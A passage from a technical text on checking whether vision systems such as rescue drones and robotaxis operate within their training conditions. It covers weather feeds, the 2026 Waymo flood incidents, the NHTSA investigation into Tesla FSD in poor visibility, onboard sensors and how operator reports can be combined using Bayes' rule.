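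C(d) / C(0) = e^(−3d/V)

where V is the reported visibility. If the drone's camera is 60 m from a swimmer and V is 1,500 m, 89% of the contrast remains. A visibility that would keep many private pilots on the ground thus has little effect on this picture. But if mist lies over the cold water and V is only 150 m there, 30% of the contrast remains, and the airport's report gives no sign of it.

The formula also assumes an even haze, but snow consists of separate flakes, and one close to the lens can hide a swimmer's head whatever the average visibility. The team could include the drone's altitude and the reported visibility in its profile as a pair. This would distinguish low flights in haze from high ones, but it would not detect mist over the river, because the visibility is measured 18 km away.

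### The age of a report

With hourly reports from an airport, a storm moving at 50 km/h travels 50 km between reports. At a random moment, the latest report is 30 minutes old on average, and the storm has moved 25 km since. A storm 10 km across passes over the airport in 12 minutes, so a regular report has a one in five chance of recording it. An extra report may record it if the change in weather is sharp enough to trigger one. With radar images every five minutes, the storm moves about 4 km between updates.

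A check can give each attribute an age limit based on how quickly that attribute changes. An hour-old temperature is usually still close to the current one, but an hour-old rainfall figure may be useless. Once a value passes its limit, the software should mark it "unknown" instead of continuing to use it, since "no rain" and "no recent information about rain" call for different responses.

More frequent reports from a weather station don't help if the storm misses the station. This happened in Atlanta in May 2026, during a series of floods that tested how well a large autonomous-vehicle operator could use weather feeds.

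### The Waymo floods of 2026

On 20 April, San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain, according to KSAT's *Waymo temporarily pauses San Antonio operations after vehicle entered flooded road* (2026). An empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the car was on a road with a 40 mph limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it continued at reduced speed.

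A flash flood warning for the county ran until 6 p.m. that day. *Did construction cause Loop 1604 flooding?* (Brnger and Cienfuegos, 2026) also shows a state traffic camera's view of cars in deep water on a highway shortly after 3:30 p.m. The recall report doesn't give the time the taxi entered the water, so it is unclear whether the warning came first.

Waymo paused its service in the city and restricted where and when its cars could drive. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo added weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) refers to a software update that addressed the issue, but the recall report describes only these restrictions and says that Waymo was still developing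 the final remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, required an amended report describing that remedy. As of late November, no such report appears to be public.

FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a Waymo car in Austin had the opposite problem in early May. It stopped for water on the road and blocked traffic, but witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily.

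The Atlanta flood came on 20 May, with the new weather controls already in place. FOX 5 Atlanta's *LIVE BLOG* followed the storm as it developed, and AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) gives the reading of a rain gauge near the city centre. Together they yield this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:50 | Start of the two hours in which the gauge measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) |
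| 4:49 | Notice of a strong, nearly stationary thunderstorm over the city |
| 5:16 | Flash flood warning, after 1 to 1.5 inches of rain across the warned area |
| 5:32 | Report that state traffic cameras show cars driving through floodwater on a motorway |
| 5:50 | End of the gauge's two-hour period |
| 6:23 | Some of the water has receded, but the warning still runs until 11:15 |

According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, Waymo said that an unoccupied car became stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own triggers took effect. If this is right, the car was in the water before 5:16, and the official warning came too late to prevent this.

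The notice at 4:49 could have given 27 more minutes of warning, since a strong storm that barely moves can drop all its rain on one district. But a rule that stopped the cars for every such notice would cause many false alarms. The same live blog has three more thunderstorm notices from that evening for other parts of Georgia, and none mentions flooding.

Querying the airport station would have been worse than waiting for the warning. The storm missed Hartsfield-Jackson airport and its official rain gauge altogether, while radar estimates for parts of central Atlanta reached 3.3 inches, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Metro Atlanta holiday weekend weather to bring daily storm rounds*. Because the storm was nearly stationary, even an airport report from the same minute would have shown little or no rain. The airport gauge in San Antonio did record the downpour there a month earlier.

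Even accurate rainfall data for the right place would not have shown how deep the water on the road was. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Daily showers through Memorial Day and beyond to bring rain, flood risks* (2026), Weather Service forecaster Vaughn Smith blamed poor drainage. He noted that some creeks had not risen as fast as the water on the roads, so gauges on those creeks would also have been a poor guide to the road flooding. The flooding did not match the warning period either. Some of the water drained within about an hour, but standing water still closed one street the next morning, long after the warning was due to expire.

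Rachael Knudsen, a video journalist, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the Waymo she was riding in got stuck three times on a trip that normally takes 20 minutes. It drove into one flooded road at normal speed, and twice a customer service agent had to reverse it out of the water. Waymo said that only one vehicle needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were delayed. It also said that official alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring, but did not say what the others showed that afternoon.

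Over the following days, Waymo paused service based on forecasts instead of waiting for flooding. On 22 May it announced pauses in Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of expected severe weather (The Washington Times, 2026). Including Atlanta and Nashville, the pauses covered six cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Service in Atlanta resumed after a week.

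San Francisco flooded on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell downtown, the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. At least five cars still stalled in flooded streets. One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before staff moved her car remotely. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo stopped the service at about 11 a.m., when cars were already blocking traffic.

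In Atlanta, the official information came too late, according to Waymo. In San Francisco, the company had hours of notice, but its rule for acting on forecasts was wrong. It reduced the fleet when street conditions required stopping the service completely. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that when more storms approached the following week, Waymo paused the service at 4 a.m. on Monday, 23 November, after several days of talks with the city.

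### Operating limits and training coverage

The floods provide good evidence about weather feeds but little about covariate shift. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so their failures do not show how a camera-only system would behave. In San Antonio, the car's sensors also detected the water but the car kept driving, an error that a better-trained detector would not necessarily have prevented. Knudsen's account of a car entering water at normal speed is more consistent with a failure to recognise the flood, but a passenger cannot see what the car detected.

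Waymo's weather triggers also differ from a context check because they test whether the weather is within the cars' declared ODD, not how many flooded streets the training data contain. Waymo has not published that figure. The recall report says that the company changed the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more conditions, which narrowed the ODD. California regulators formally approve a company's ODD, and Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded version in November 2025.

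Deep water can wash a car away even if the car recognises it, so pausing during a flood may be right even when the training data include thousands of floods. Conversely, a rescue drone may be allowed to fly in light snow that its training data cover poorly. To check coverage with weather feeds, a team therefore has to look up each reported condition in a profile of the training data instead of comparing it with a list of forbidden conditions.

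### Warning before departure

The clearest advantage of a forecast is that the operator can still postpone the journey. Waymo's pause on 23 November was such a decision, as was an earlier one in December 2025, when it stopped its San Francisco service during severe weather. Waymo told customers that the reason was a National Weather Service flash flood warning, according to Futurism's *Christmas Break*.

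Such pauses disrupt service, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they were necessary, because there is no record of how the parked cars would have coped. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, so a rule that stops service across a whole city because of a forecast prevents many trips that would have gone well. A drone team that flies a few missions a month can use a more cautious rule, unless the missions it cancels are rescues.

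Feeds can also cover conditions that no onboard camera can see yet. On the July evening in Texas, forecasters expected the San Antonio River near Elmendorf to crest early the following afternoon, as water from earlier rain moved downstream. A drone launched there the next day might have flown under a dry sky over a fast, brown river that had flooded its banks. The rainfall attribute would have read zero, and a tagger trained on weather might have returned "clear". A river-level forecast would have warned the team that the scene could look different from the training flights.

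External feeds can also help with events unrelated to weather. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the company's plan to supply its cars with information about power outages, after one in San Francisco in December 2025 left them struggling at dark traffic lights. With this information, a car can detect that lights are out at many junctions beyond the one it can see.

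### Information from road authorities

Road authorities often know things that weather services do not measure. In San Antonio and Atlanta, state traffic cameras showed water on the road, so nobody had to infer it from rainfall. Georgia's transport department also takes reports of problems on state roads by phone. A burst water main would not appear in a weather feed, but someone might report it to the city within minutes. When the Atlanta newspaper asked Waymo how its cars would respond to that kind of flooding, the company did not answer.

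External feeds could also warn vehicles about roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers a separate Waymo recall over cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones. California later barred the company's taxis from the state's freeways after incidents that included entering construction zones. Authorities plan most roadworks in advance, so they could send a vehicle the location and dates before the site comes into view.

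TM4CAD, a research project for Europe's national road authorities, developed this idea under the name "distributed ODD awareness". A vehicle measures some attributes of its ODD itself and receives others from road operators, weather services or other vehicles. This division also suits a coverage check, because an authority can report that a road is wet without knowing anything about the vehicles' training data, and each vehicle's software can then compare the report with the conditions in its own training data.

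A message that a road is flooded should include the location, the time of the observation and how it was made, so that the software can treat a camera image from two minutes ago differently from a telephone call an hour ago. The sender and the developers of the vision system also need to agree on what "flooded" means, because 10 cm of water may be passable by a road operator's standards and still change the whole street's appearance in the camera image.

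Authorities concentrate their cameras and weather stations on major roads and have little reason to install any along a wild stretch of river. For the rescue drone, the nearest useful feeds may be a river gauge upstream and an airport weather station in the next valley. The drone has to use onboard instruments to detect conditions at its own location, such as mist over the water or ice on the lens.

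## Onboard sensors

Instruments on the drone measure conditions at the camera when it takes the image. Most vehicles already carry several of these instruments for other purposes. For example, a drone needs an inertial unit to stay level, and its camera has to set an exposure.

### What each sensor reveals

Some sensors measure a condition directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. Others respond to an effect of the condition, so the software has to infer the cause, such as rain when the wipers are on. Direct measurements are wrong mainly because of poor calibration, blockage or delay. Inferences can also be wrong because two causes can have the same effect.

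| Sensor | What it responds to | What software can infer | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensor | Light falling on it | Daylight, dusk, heavy cloud | Dirt, shade from the vehicle |
| Thermometer | Its own temperature | Risk of ice, snow or rain | Warm motors, slow response |
| Rain sensor | Water on a patch of glass | Rain | Road spray, dirt |
| Wiper state | The driver's or controller's setting | Rain | Washing, wipers left on |
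| Inertial unit | Acceleration and rotation | Gusts, rough road, blurred images | A damaged propeller |
| Exposure and gain | Brightness of the picture | Light level | Snow on the ground |
| Lidar | Reflected laser pulses | Visibility | Dirty cover, viewing angle |
| Radar | Reflected radio waves | Objects the camera should also detect | Weak echoes, clutter |

The camera's own settings give a rough light measurement at no extra cost. An automatic camera adjusts its shutter time t, its aperture number N and its sensitivity S (the ISO value, set by the gain) to suit the scene. Photographers combine them into an exposure value:

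EV = log₂(N² / t) − log₂(S / 100)

A camera's exposure value, calculated from its aperture, shutter speed and ISO, rises by one when the scene becomes twice as bright. At f/2.8, 1/1000 of a second and ISO 100, the value is 12.9. If a drone's camera is using 1/60 of a second and ISO 1600 by dusk, at the same aperture, the value is 4.9 and the scene is about 270 times darker. The camera measures reflected light, so strong light on a dark river can produce the same settings as weaker light on a snowy bank. A separate upward-facing sensor can distinguish the two cases by measuring the incoming light. A scene that looks bright under weak light probably has snow on the ground, which weather reports often leave out.

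Exposure also affects blur. If the drone rotates at ω degrees per second and the image has k pixels per degree, the smear in pixels is

b = ω · t · k

A camera with a 50° field of view and an image 768 pixels wide has about 15 pixels per degree. A gust that turns it at 30° per second smears the image by 8 pixels with an exposure of 1/60 of a second, but by less than half a pixel at 1/1000. An 8-pixel smear would make a swimmer's head 10 pixels wide hard to recognise. The inertial unit measures this rotation, but it usually sits on the drone's frame, while the camera hangs from a damped mount that absorbs some of the movement, so the software should use the mount's motion if it can.

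A thermometer's slow response can hide a hazard. Suppose the team takes the drone out of a van at 20 °C into air at −1 °C. After t minutes, the thermometer reads −1 + 21e^(−t/τ) °C, where τ is its time constant in minutes. If τ is two minutes, the reading takes about six minutes to fall to zero, and until then a check based on it would find no risk of ice. Heat from the motors may keep the reading too high for the whole flight.

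A car's rain sensor shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle where dry glass reflects it back. Water on the glass lets some of the light escape, so less returns. The sensor also responds to spray from a lorry as if it were rain, but this may not matter much for a camera behind the same windscreen, because spray obscures its view too.

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can estimate visibility at the vehicle itself. Gadd, in *Handling change during operation*, reproduces an example in which lidar's range shrinks as rainfall increases from 0 to 9 and then 17 mm per hour. In uniform fog, the strength of the return from an object at distance r is proportional to

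e^(−6r/V) / r²

where V is the visibility, defined as for airport reports. The exponent is twice the one for a camera's contrast because the pulse travels out and back. A car approaching a road sign can compare returns from two distances. If the return from 100 m, multiplied by the distance squared, is 37% of the corresponding figure from 50 m, then e^(−300/V) = 0.37 and V is about 300 m. Using the same sign twice cancels the effect of its colour, but not of a change in viewing angle. Infrared light also passes through smoke and thin haze more easily than visible light, so the estimate can be too high for a camera.

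Fog hardly affects radar, so radar is little use for measuring fog by itself but is a good reference for the camera. Gadd describes radar as immune to lighting and effective in a variety of weather. If radar tracks a car out to 120 m but the camera loses it beyond 40 m, poor visibility is a likely reason. The comparison needs an object that both sensors should detect, and an empty river may not provide one. A swimmer's head returns only a weak echo, which waves can hide.

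Software can detect dirt or water on the lens by looking for areas of the image that hardly change during several seconds of flight, since a drop or patch of mud stays in place while the scene moves past. This test doesn't work while the drone hovers, and it can flag the drone's own landing leg as dirt. A drop may remain on the lens after the rain has stopped, so "lens wet" and "raining" should be separate attributes.

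A training profile can include these attributes only if the team knows their values for the training images. Image files often store the shutter time and sensitivity, so a team can usually recover exposure for old footage. For vibration and temperature, the team normally needs the flight logs, which many public datasets lack.

### Predicting glare from the sun's position

A drone can predict glare by comparing the direction of the sun with the direction of its camera. Position and time give the sun's elevation h, which was about 8° in the January example at 47° north. They also give its azimuth A, or compass direction:

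cos A = (sin δ − sin φ sin h) / (cos φ cos h)

Here φ is the latitude and δ the sun's declination. The formula gives an angle from north, which the software subtracts from 360° in the afternoon. On that January afternoon the sun's azimuth is 226°, roughly south-west. The compass supplies the camera's heading ψ and the camera mount its pitch e, which is negative when the camera points down. The angle γ between the camera's line of sight and the sun follows from

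cos γ = sin h sin e + cos h cos e cos(A − ψ)

If a car's camera looks level towards the south-west, the sun is 8° from the centre of its image. The drone's camera points 30° down, so the sun is 38° from the centre and outside the image, because the field of view reaches only 25° in each direction.

When the sun is 8° above the horizon, still water reflects it 8° below the horizon, only 22° from the centre of the drone's picture. Water also reflects about 40% of the light from such a low sun, compared with 2% when the sun is overhead. Ripples spread the glare further, since tilting the surface by 5° turns the reflected light by 10°. A glare check designed for cars would give no warning over the river because it tests only the angle to the sun itself.

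The team can run this calculation for the whole route before take-off and, for example, search a south-west-facing stretch in the morning. The calculation leaves out clouds, hills and buildings, so it predicts only where glare is possible. A light sensor can detect whether the sun is shining. Errors in the inputs matter most when the sun is near the edge of the image. Metal close to the compass can shift the heading by several degrees, and a clock that is one hour slow would place the January sun 13° too far south and 7° too high.

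### Vehicles as weather stations

Windscreen wipers provide the clearest evidence that vehicles can measure weather better than remote services. Rabiei, Haberlandt and colleagues (2013) explored using cars as moving rain gauges, with wipers or optical sensors to measure the rain. Bartos, Park and colleagues (2019) then tested the idea on records from nearly 70 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in *Windshield wipers on connected vehicles produce high-accuracy rainfall maps*.

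The preprint *Vehicles as sensors* (2018) examines three summer storms from 2014, one large, one medium and one small. For each car, it compares the wipers, weather radar and nearby rain gauges with video from behind the windscreen, in which two reviewers independently looked for new drops striking the glass. The radar was in Detroit, and the gauges belonged to private weather stations within 2 km of the car.

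| Source | Detected rain when it was raining | Reported dry when it was dry |
|---|---|---|
| Wipers | 93.1% | 98.2% |
| Radar | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| Gauges | 44.5% | 96.7% |

The wipers missed 6.9% of the rain, slightly less than the radar (10.5%) and much less than the gauges. Wipers respond within seconds, whereas the radar and gauges supplied figures only every five minutes. When Bartos and colleagues compared the sources with the video at three-second intervals, the wipers detected 97.0% of the rain, 5.2 percentage points more than the radar, and their lead in recognising dry moments grew to 7.7 points.

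The gauges may have measured the rain at their own sites correctly, since a shower can hit a car and miss a gauge 2 km away. Official gauges would probably have done worse. Bartos and colleagues rejected them because the National Weather Service had only one in the city, which reported hourly at best, and its parent agency, NOAA, also had only one, which reported every 15 minutes at best.

The design somewhat favours the wipers because the reviewers looked for drops on the windscreen, which also make drivers switch on the wipers. Road spray could therefore count as rain in both. The team avoided winter storms to keep snow out of the data, so the results do not carry over to snow. Wiper speed was a poor guide to how hard it was raining, so a context check could use the wipers to detect rain but would need another source for its intensity. The software also has to ignore wiping during windscreen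 washing, which was easy in this study because the cars recorded the washer under a separate code.

Combining radar with data from car wipers detects rain better than radar alone. Bartos and colleagues started with the radar's rainfall map, lowered its values around cars with their wipers off, and raised them where wipers were running but the radar showed little or no rain. To test the new map, they left out one car at a time and predicted whether it had encountered rain. The area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.878 for radar alone to 0.957. The method needed few cars; the preprint reports that typically fewer than ten were active at once. A drone has no wipers, but its team could use such a map where a road runs along the river.

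Waymo applies the same idea to a commercial fleet, and its cars reportedly detect drizzle that radar misses. Waymo's post *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) calls each car a "mobile weather station" that collects data for its own driving and shares them with other cars in the city. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car slows down when it detects less grip. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The post does not report how accurately the cars measure fog or rain, so it is much weaker evidence than the wiper study. As in the Atlanta floods, rainfall figures do not give the depth of water on a particular road, but a car that has just been there may be able to warn the others.

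### The Tesla visibility investigation

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone to detect the road and everything on it. A separate part of the software, the degradation detection system, is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began an engineering analysis, EA26002, of whether the system does this. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened it. NHTSA must carry out such an analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

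Tesla introduced the system in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). In November 2023, a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to the regulator on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

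NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes the four crashes that prompted it, including one that killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine incidents, including one death, and was examining six more. In the crashes it had reviewed, it found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and "airborne obscurants" like dust, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar environments, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

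Tesla's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Tesla claimed no possible benefit in the other six, and "affected" does not necessarily mean "prevented". A second document titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, recounts Tesla's April 2025 claim that a separate improvement, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The term seems to mean that the software uses the camera sensor's raw readings instead of finished pictures. This could help in glare, but raw readings cannot recover an object that dust hides completely.

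Tesla did not immediately respond to Reuters when the investigation was upgraded. Tesla says on its website that drivers must supervise FSD at all times, but its other public statements have made stronger claims. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, quotes a Tesla post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asked Tesla whether these statements were accurate.

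In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier. The agency considers the document particularly relevant to the design changes and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, but does not describe its contents in the letter. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and about how much time passes between an obstruction appearing, the system recognizing it, the alert and the handover to the driver.

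For two versions of the visibility monitor, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, NHTSA requests the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust. If the monitor was trained on very few images of dust, a dust storm may be as far outside its training data as it is outside the driving model's. NHTSA also asks for the alarm threshold, for counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility led to more misses.

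Tesla's reply was due on 12 August, but as of late November, no reply, recall or closure of the investigation appears to be public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's investigation page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

NHTSA has not concluded that the system is defective. Nine incidents do not give a failure rate, because crash reports leave out drives on which an alert came in time and drives on which the system missed poor visibility but no crash followed. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage, which would help to compare the number of crashes with the distance driven. It also believes there may be more crashes than it knows of, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search.

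### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables two parts that should protect against each other's failures. For example, low sun can hide a car from a detector and also wash out the image details that a visibility monitor using the same camera needs to recognise the problem. Tesla has not published how its monitor works, but names such as "Vision Failsafe" suggest that it uses the camera images. The late alerts are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

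An invented example for the rescue drone shows how much a shared cause of failure matters. Out of 1,000 flights in poor visibility, 800 are in light mist and 200 in direct glare. The detector misses a swimmer on 10% of the misty flights and 60% of those in glare. A monitor that uses the same camera fails to warn on 5% of the misty flights and 60% of those in glare. A monitor with an independent sensor fails to warn on 20% of flights in either condition.

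| Number of flights with | Light mist | Direct glare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missed swimmer | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No warning from the camera-based monitor | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| A missed swimmer and no warning from that monitor | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| No warning from the independent sensor | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| A missed swimmer and no warning from that sensor | 16 | 24 | 40 |

If the detector and the camera-based monitor failed independently overall, their failure rates of 20% and 16% would result in 32 missed swimmers without a warning. The actual number is 76, because both fail more often in glare. The independent sensor reduces it to 40, even though it fails more often overall than the camera-based monitor. The table assumes that the detector and the camera-based monitor fail independently within each condition. If they always failed together in glare, there would be 120 missed swimmers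 without a warning in glare alone.

Musk's objection to radar applies to its use for detecting other vehicles, where noisy readings can make the combined result worse. A radar used only as a monitor does not have to feed into the detector. It can trigger a warning when it tracks a vehicle that the cameras have missed. It can still cause false alarms, and each additional monitor adds its own. If two monitors each raise a false alarm on 2% of clear flights and their errors are unrelated, together they will raise false alarms on almost 4%.

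Added weight also shortens a drone's flight. The power needed to hover grows roughly with mass to the power of 1.5, so adding a 250 g lidar to a 1.5 kg drone cuts a 30-minute flight to about 24 minutes, before counting the power the lidar itself uses. Someone also has to calibrate the new sensor and keep it clean. Adding a sensor later is even harder. Jalopnik points out that a recall could in theory make Tesla reactivate the radar in older cars, but newer cars have no radar.

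Some checks that don't rely on the camera need no new hardware. For example, a system can predict sun glare from its position, its heading and the time. Fog and dust are harder to check for because they can't be predicted from time and place.

Separate sensors can fail from the same cause. Freezing rain may cover the camera, the lidar and the light sensor within the same minute, and a weak battery affects every instrument on the drone. The software should treat a sensor that has stopped responding as "unknown", and treat several failing together as a warning sign. A person on the riverbank doesn't depend on the drone's lenses or battery, and may be able to see the ice forming.

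## Observations from human operators

People can report conditions that no sensor on the drone measures and no tagger has a label for. But they report irregularly, and they are often wrong about the place, the time or the severity.

### What people can add

Rescuers, callers and local people can supply details that an airport weather report from 18 km away would not contain. A rescuer on the bank can smell smoke that a tagger would label "fog", see ice forming at the water's edge, or spot a green canoe camouflaged by overhanging willows. An emergency caller may mention the missing man's white jacket, so the team knows before take-off to look for a white figure against snow. A local angler may know that warm water from a factory makes one bend of the river steam on cold mornings.

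People are the only source of data on some conditions. Adriaansen (2016), a weather researcher, told a US forum that pilots' reports are the only observations of icing above the ground.

Operators usually don't know what the training data contain, so the software should prompt them to report what they can see. For example, a drone operator can check whether there is ice on a river but can only guess whether the detector can cope with it. If the operator reports ice, the software can search the training profile for "ice along the edge" and find, say, 0 of 10,000 images. If nobody tagged the training images for ice, the software should return "coverage unknown" instead of assuming that the training data include it.

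Operators should report ordinary conditions too, without judging whether they matter. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Improving Pilot Weather Report Submission and Dissemination to Benefit Safety* (2017) describes how staff at an air traffic control centre in Fort Worth did not pass on pilots' reports that they thought contained no significant weather. A meteorologist who worked with the centre said that reports of harmless conditions were important for forecasting. An operator may think "snow on both banks" is too obvious to mention, but it could be the fact needed for the training profile.

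### Three ways to ask

Abraham and colleagues suggest asking operators for their view of the surroundings, but don't specify how. A team can use a checklist before the mission, have the software prompt operators when its confidence is low, and accept free-form reports at any time. The software then has to turn each answer into a context attribute with a time, a place and an expiry. The examples below are invented.

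| Method | Question and answer | Context attribute | Time and place | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "What covers the banks: grass, shingle, snow or something else?" "Snow." | Ground: snow | 14:40, from the launch point to the bridge | End of the flight |
| Question triggered by doubt | "Is the haze ahead fog, smoke or something else?" "Smoke." | Haze: smoke | 14:52, where the drone took the image | 5 minutes |
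| Free report | "What has changed, and where?" "Ice under the east bank, by the weir." | River surface: ice along the edge | 15:05, an area marked on the map | 30 minutes |

A checklist collects explicit negative answers, such as "no ice", but these become outdated during the flight. The software can prompt the operator when two sources disagree, for example when the tagger outputs "fog" but the nearest weather station reports clear air. Free-form reports can cover conditions that nobody thought to put on a list.

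An operator's report should include the time and place of the observation, not those of the moment the answer arrives. A drone flying at 10 m/s moves 200 m during the 20 seconds an operator might take to reply. When a report expires, its value becomes "unknown", as with an old weather report.

Nisar Ahmed's group at the University of Colorado Boulder has compared asking people for information with letting them volunteer it. In *HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021), 36 people helped a simulated drone try to catch a moving target within 15 minutes. In one run, each person could only answer the drone's questions, such as whether the target was north of the farm. In another, they could only volunteer information, and in a third they could do both.

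| Human input | Targets caught |
|---|---|
| None | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
| Answers only | 28 of 36 (77.8%) |
| Volunteered reports only | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Both | 35 of 36 (97.2%) |

The paper also gives 45.5% for the drone alone, but that doesn't correspond to a whole number of catches in 40 runs. The difference between answering and volunteering is only four catches, and an earlier experiment favoured answering. In *Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018), one wheeled robot chased another through a mock home while a person watched security cameras. The chasing robot usually finished sooner with answers to its questions than with volunteered reports alone, but the reported totals imply only 15 runs with human help. The evidence favours allowing both kinds of report but does not settle which is better.

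Participants in these experiments reported where a target was, not what the weather was like, so the capture rates don't apply to context checks. The map drawing in the 2021 interface would still be useful for these checks. People could draw an area on a map and label it "Pond" or "Trees", and the software simplified the outline. A rescuer could mark a stretch of ice in the same way. The number of areas may need a limit, since the drone failed to catch the target in three of the four runs with the most drawings, and each new area gave its planner more possible questions to consider.

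### A report as a noisy measurement

An operator's answer is evidence about the true condition, and its strength depends on how often people give that answer in each condition. Suppose the software asks, "How much ice is on the river?" This table gives invented probabilities for each answer.

| Answer | No ice | Ice along the edge | Ice across the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
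| "Along the edge" | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Across the river" | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| "Can't tell", or no reply | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Bayes' rule turns these figures into the probability of a condition c after a report r:

P(c | r) = P(r | c) P(c) / Σ_k P(r | k) P(k)

The sum runs over all the possible conditions k. Suppose that, before the operator answers, the probabilities are 60% for no ice, 30% for ice along the edge and 10% for ice across the river. If the answer is "none", the probability of no ice becomes

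0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.10) = 0.86

The answer reduces the probability of some ice from 40% to 14%, not to zero, because people easily miss thin ice at the edge.

Ahmed's group uses the same rule to combine people's statements, which it calls "soft data", with robot sensor readings. In the 2021 study, Burks and colleagues described a person by two numbers, accuracy (the share of answers that are correct) and availability (the share of questions that get an answer). For simplicity, their model treats all wrong answers as equally likely, so "east" is as likely to be confused with "west" as with "north-east". For ice or snow, a full table of error probabilities is better because people mostly confuse neighbouring categories.

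The software's estimate of an operator's accuracy may also be wrong. Burks and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose true and assumed accuracy each ranged from 30% to 95%, with 50 runs for every combination. On average, the drone did slightly better when the assumed accuracy was too low than when it was too high. This gives some support for starting with a low estimate for a new operator.

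Silence is harder to interpret. The 2021 model assumes that people are equally likely to reply whatever the true condition, so silence provides no information. That may be reasonable for direct questions, but less so for reports people volunteer. In a 2016 survey of about 700 pilots that the NTSB cites, 81% said they would rarely or never report weather that matched the forecast, and 76% said the same of benign conditions. Silence might therefore suggest good weather, but it can also mean that nobody is there to report. Aircraft avoid turbulence that is easy to see or well forecast, so few reports come from those areas (Kaluza, 2025, *Climatology of upper-tropospheric turbulence*), and ice on a stretch of river may go unreported for the same reason. The software should leave the attribute as "unknown" until someone gives an explicit answer.

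Several statements based on one glance should count as one observation, because repeated reports can give a false impression of certainty. During the 2018 experiment, a person misread what a security camera showed and made several false statements in a row. The robot's estimate quickly moved to the wrong place, though correct reports later brought it back.

People also sometimes give false answers on purpose. One participant in the 2021 study did so to steer the drone away from a town where it kept searching. An operator who wants a rescue flight to continue might falsely answer "no snow". Giving operators a separate way to instruct the drone would remove one reason to falsify a report.

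### Weather reports from pilots

Pilots' weather reports, known as PIREPs, are an example of operators' observations being collected on a national scale. A PIREP gives the type of aircraft, its position and altitude, the time, and at least one observed condition, such as icing, turbulence or cloud. Pilots usually radio the report to someone on the ground, who types it into a national system. A single report can lead a forecaster to issue or withdraw a warning.

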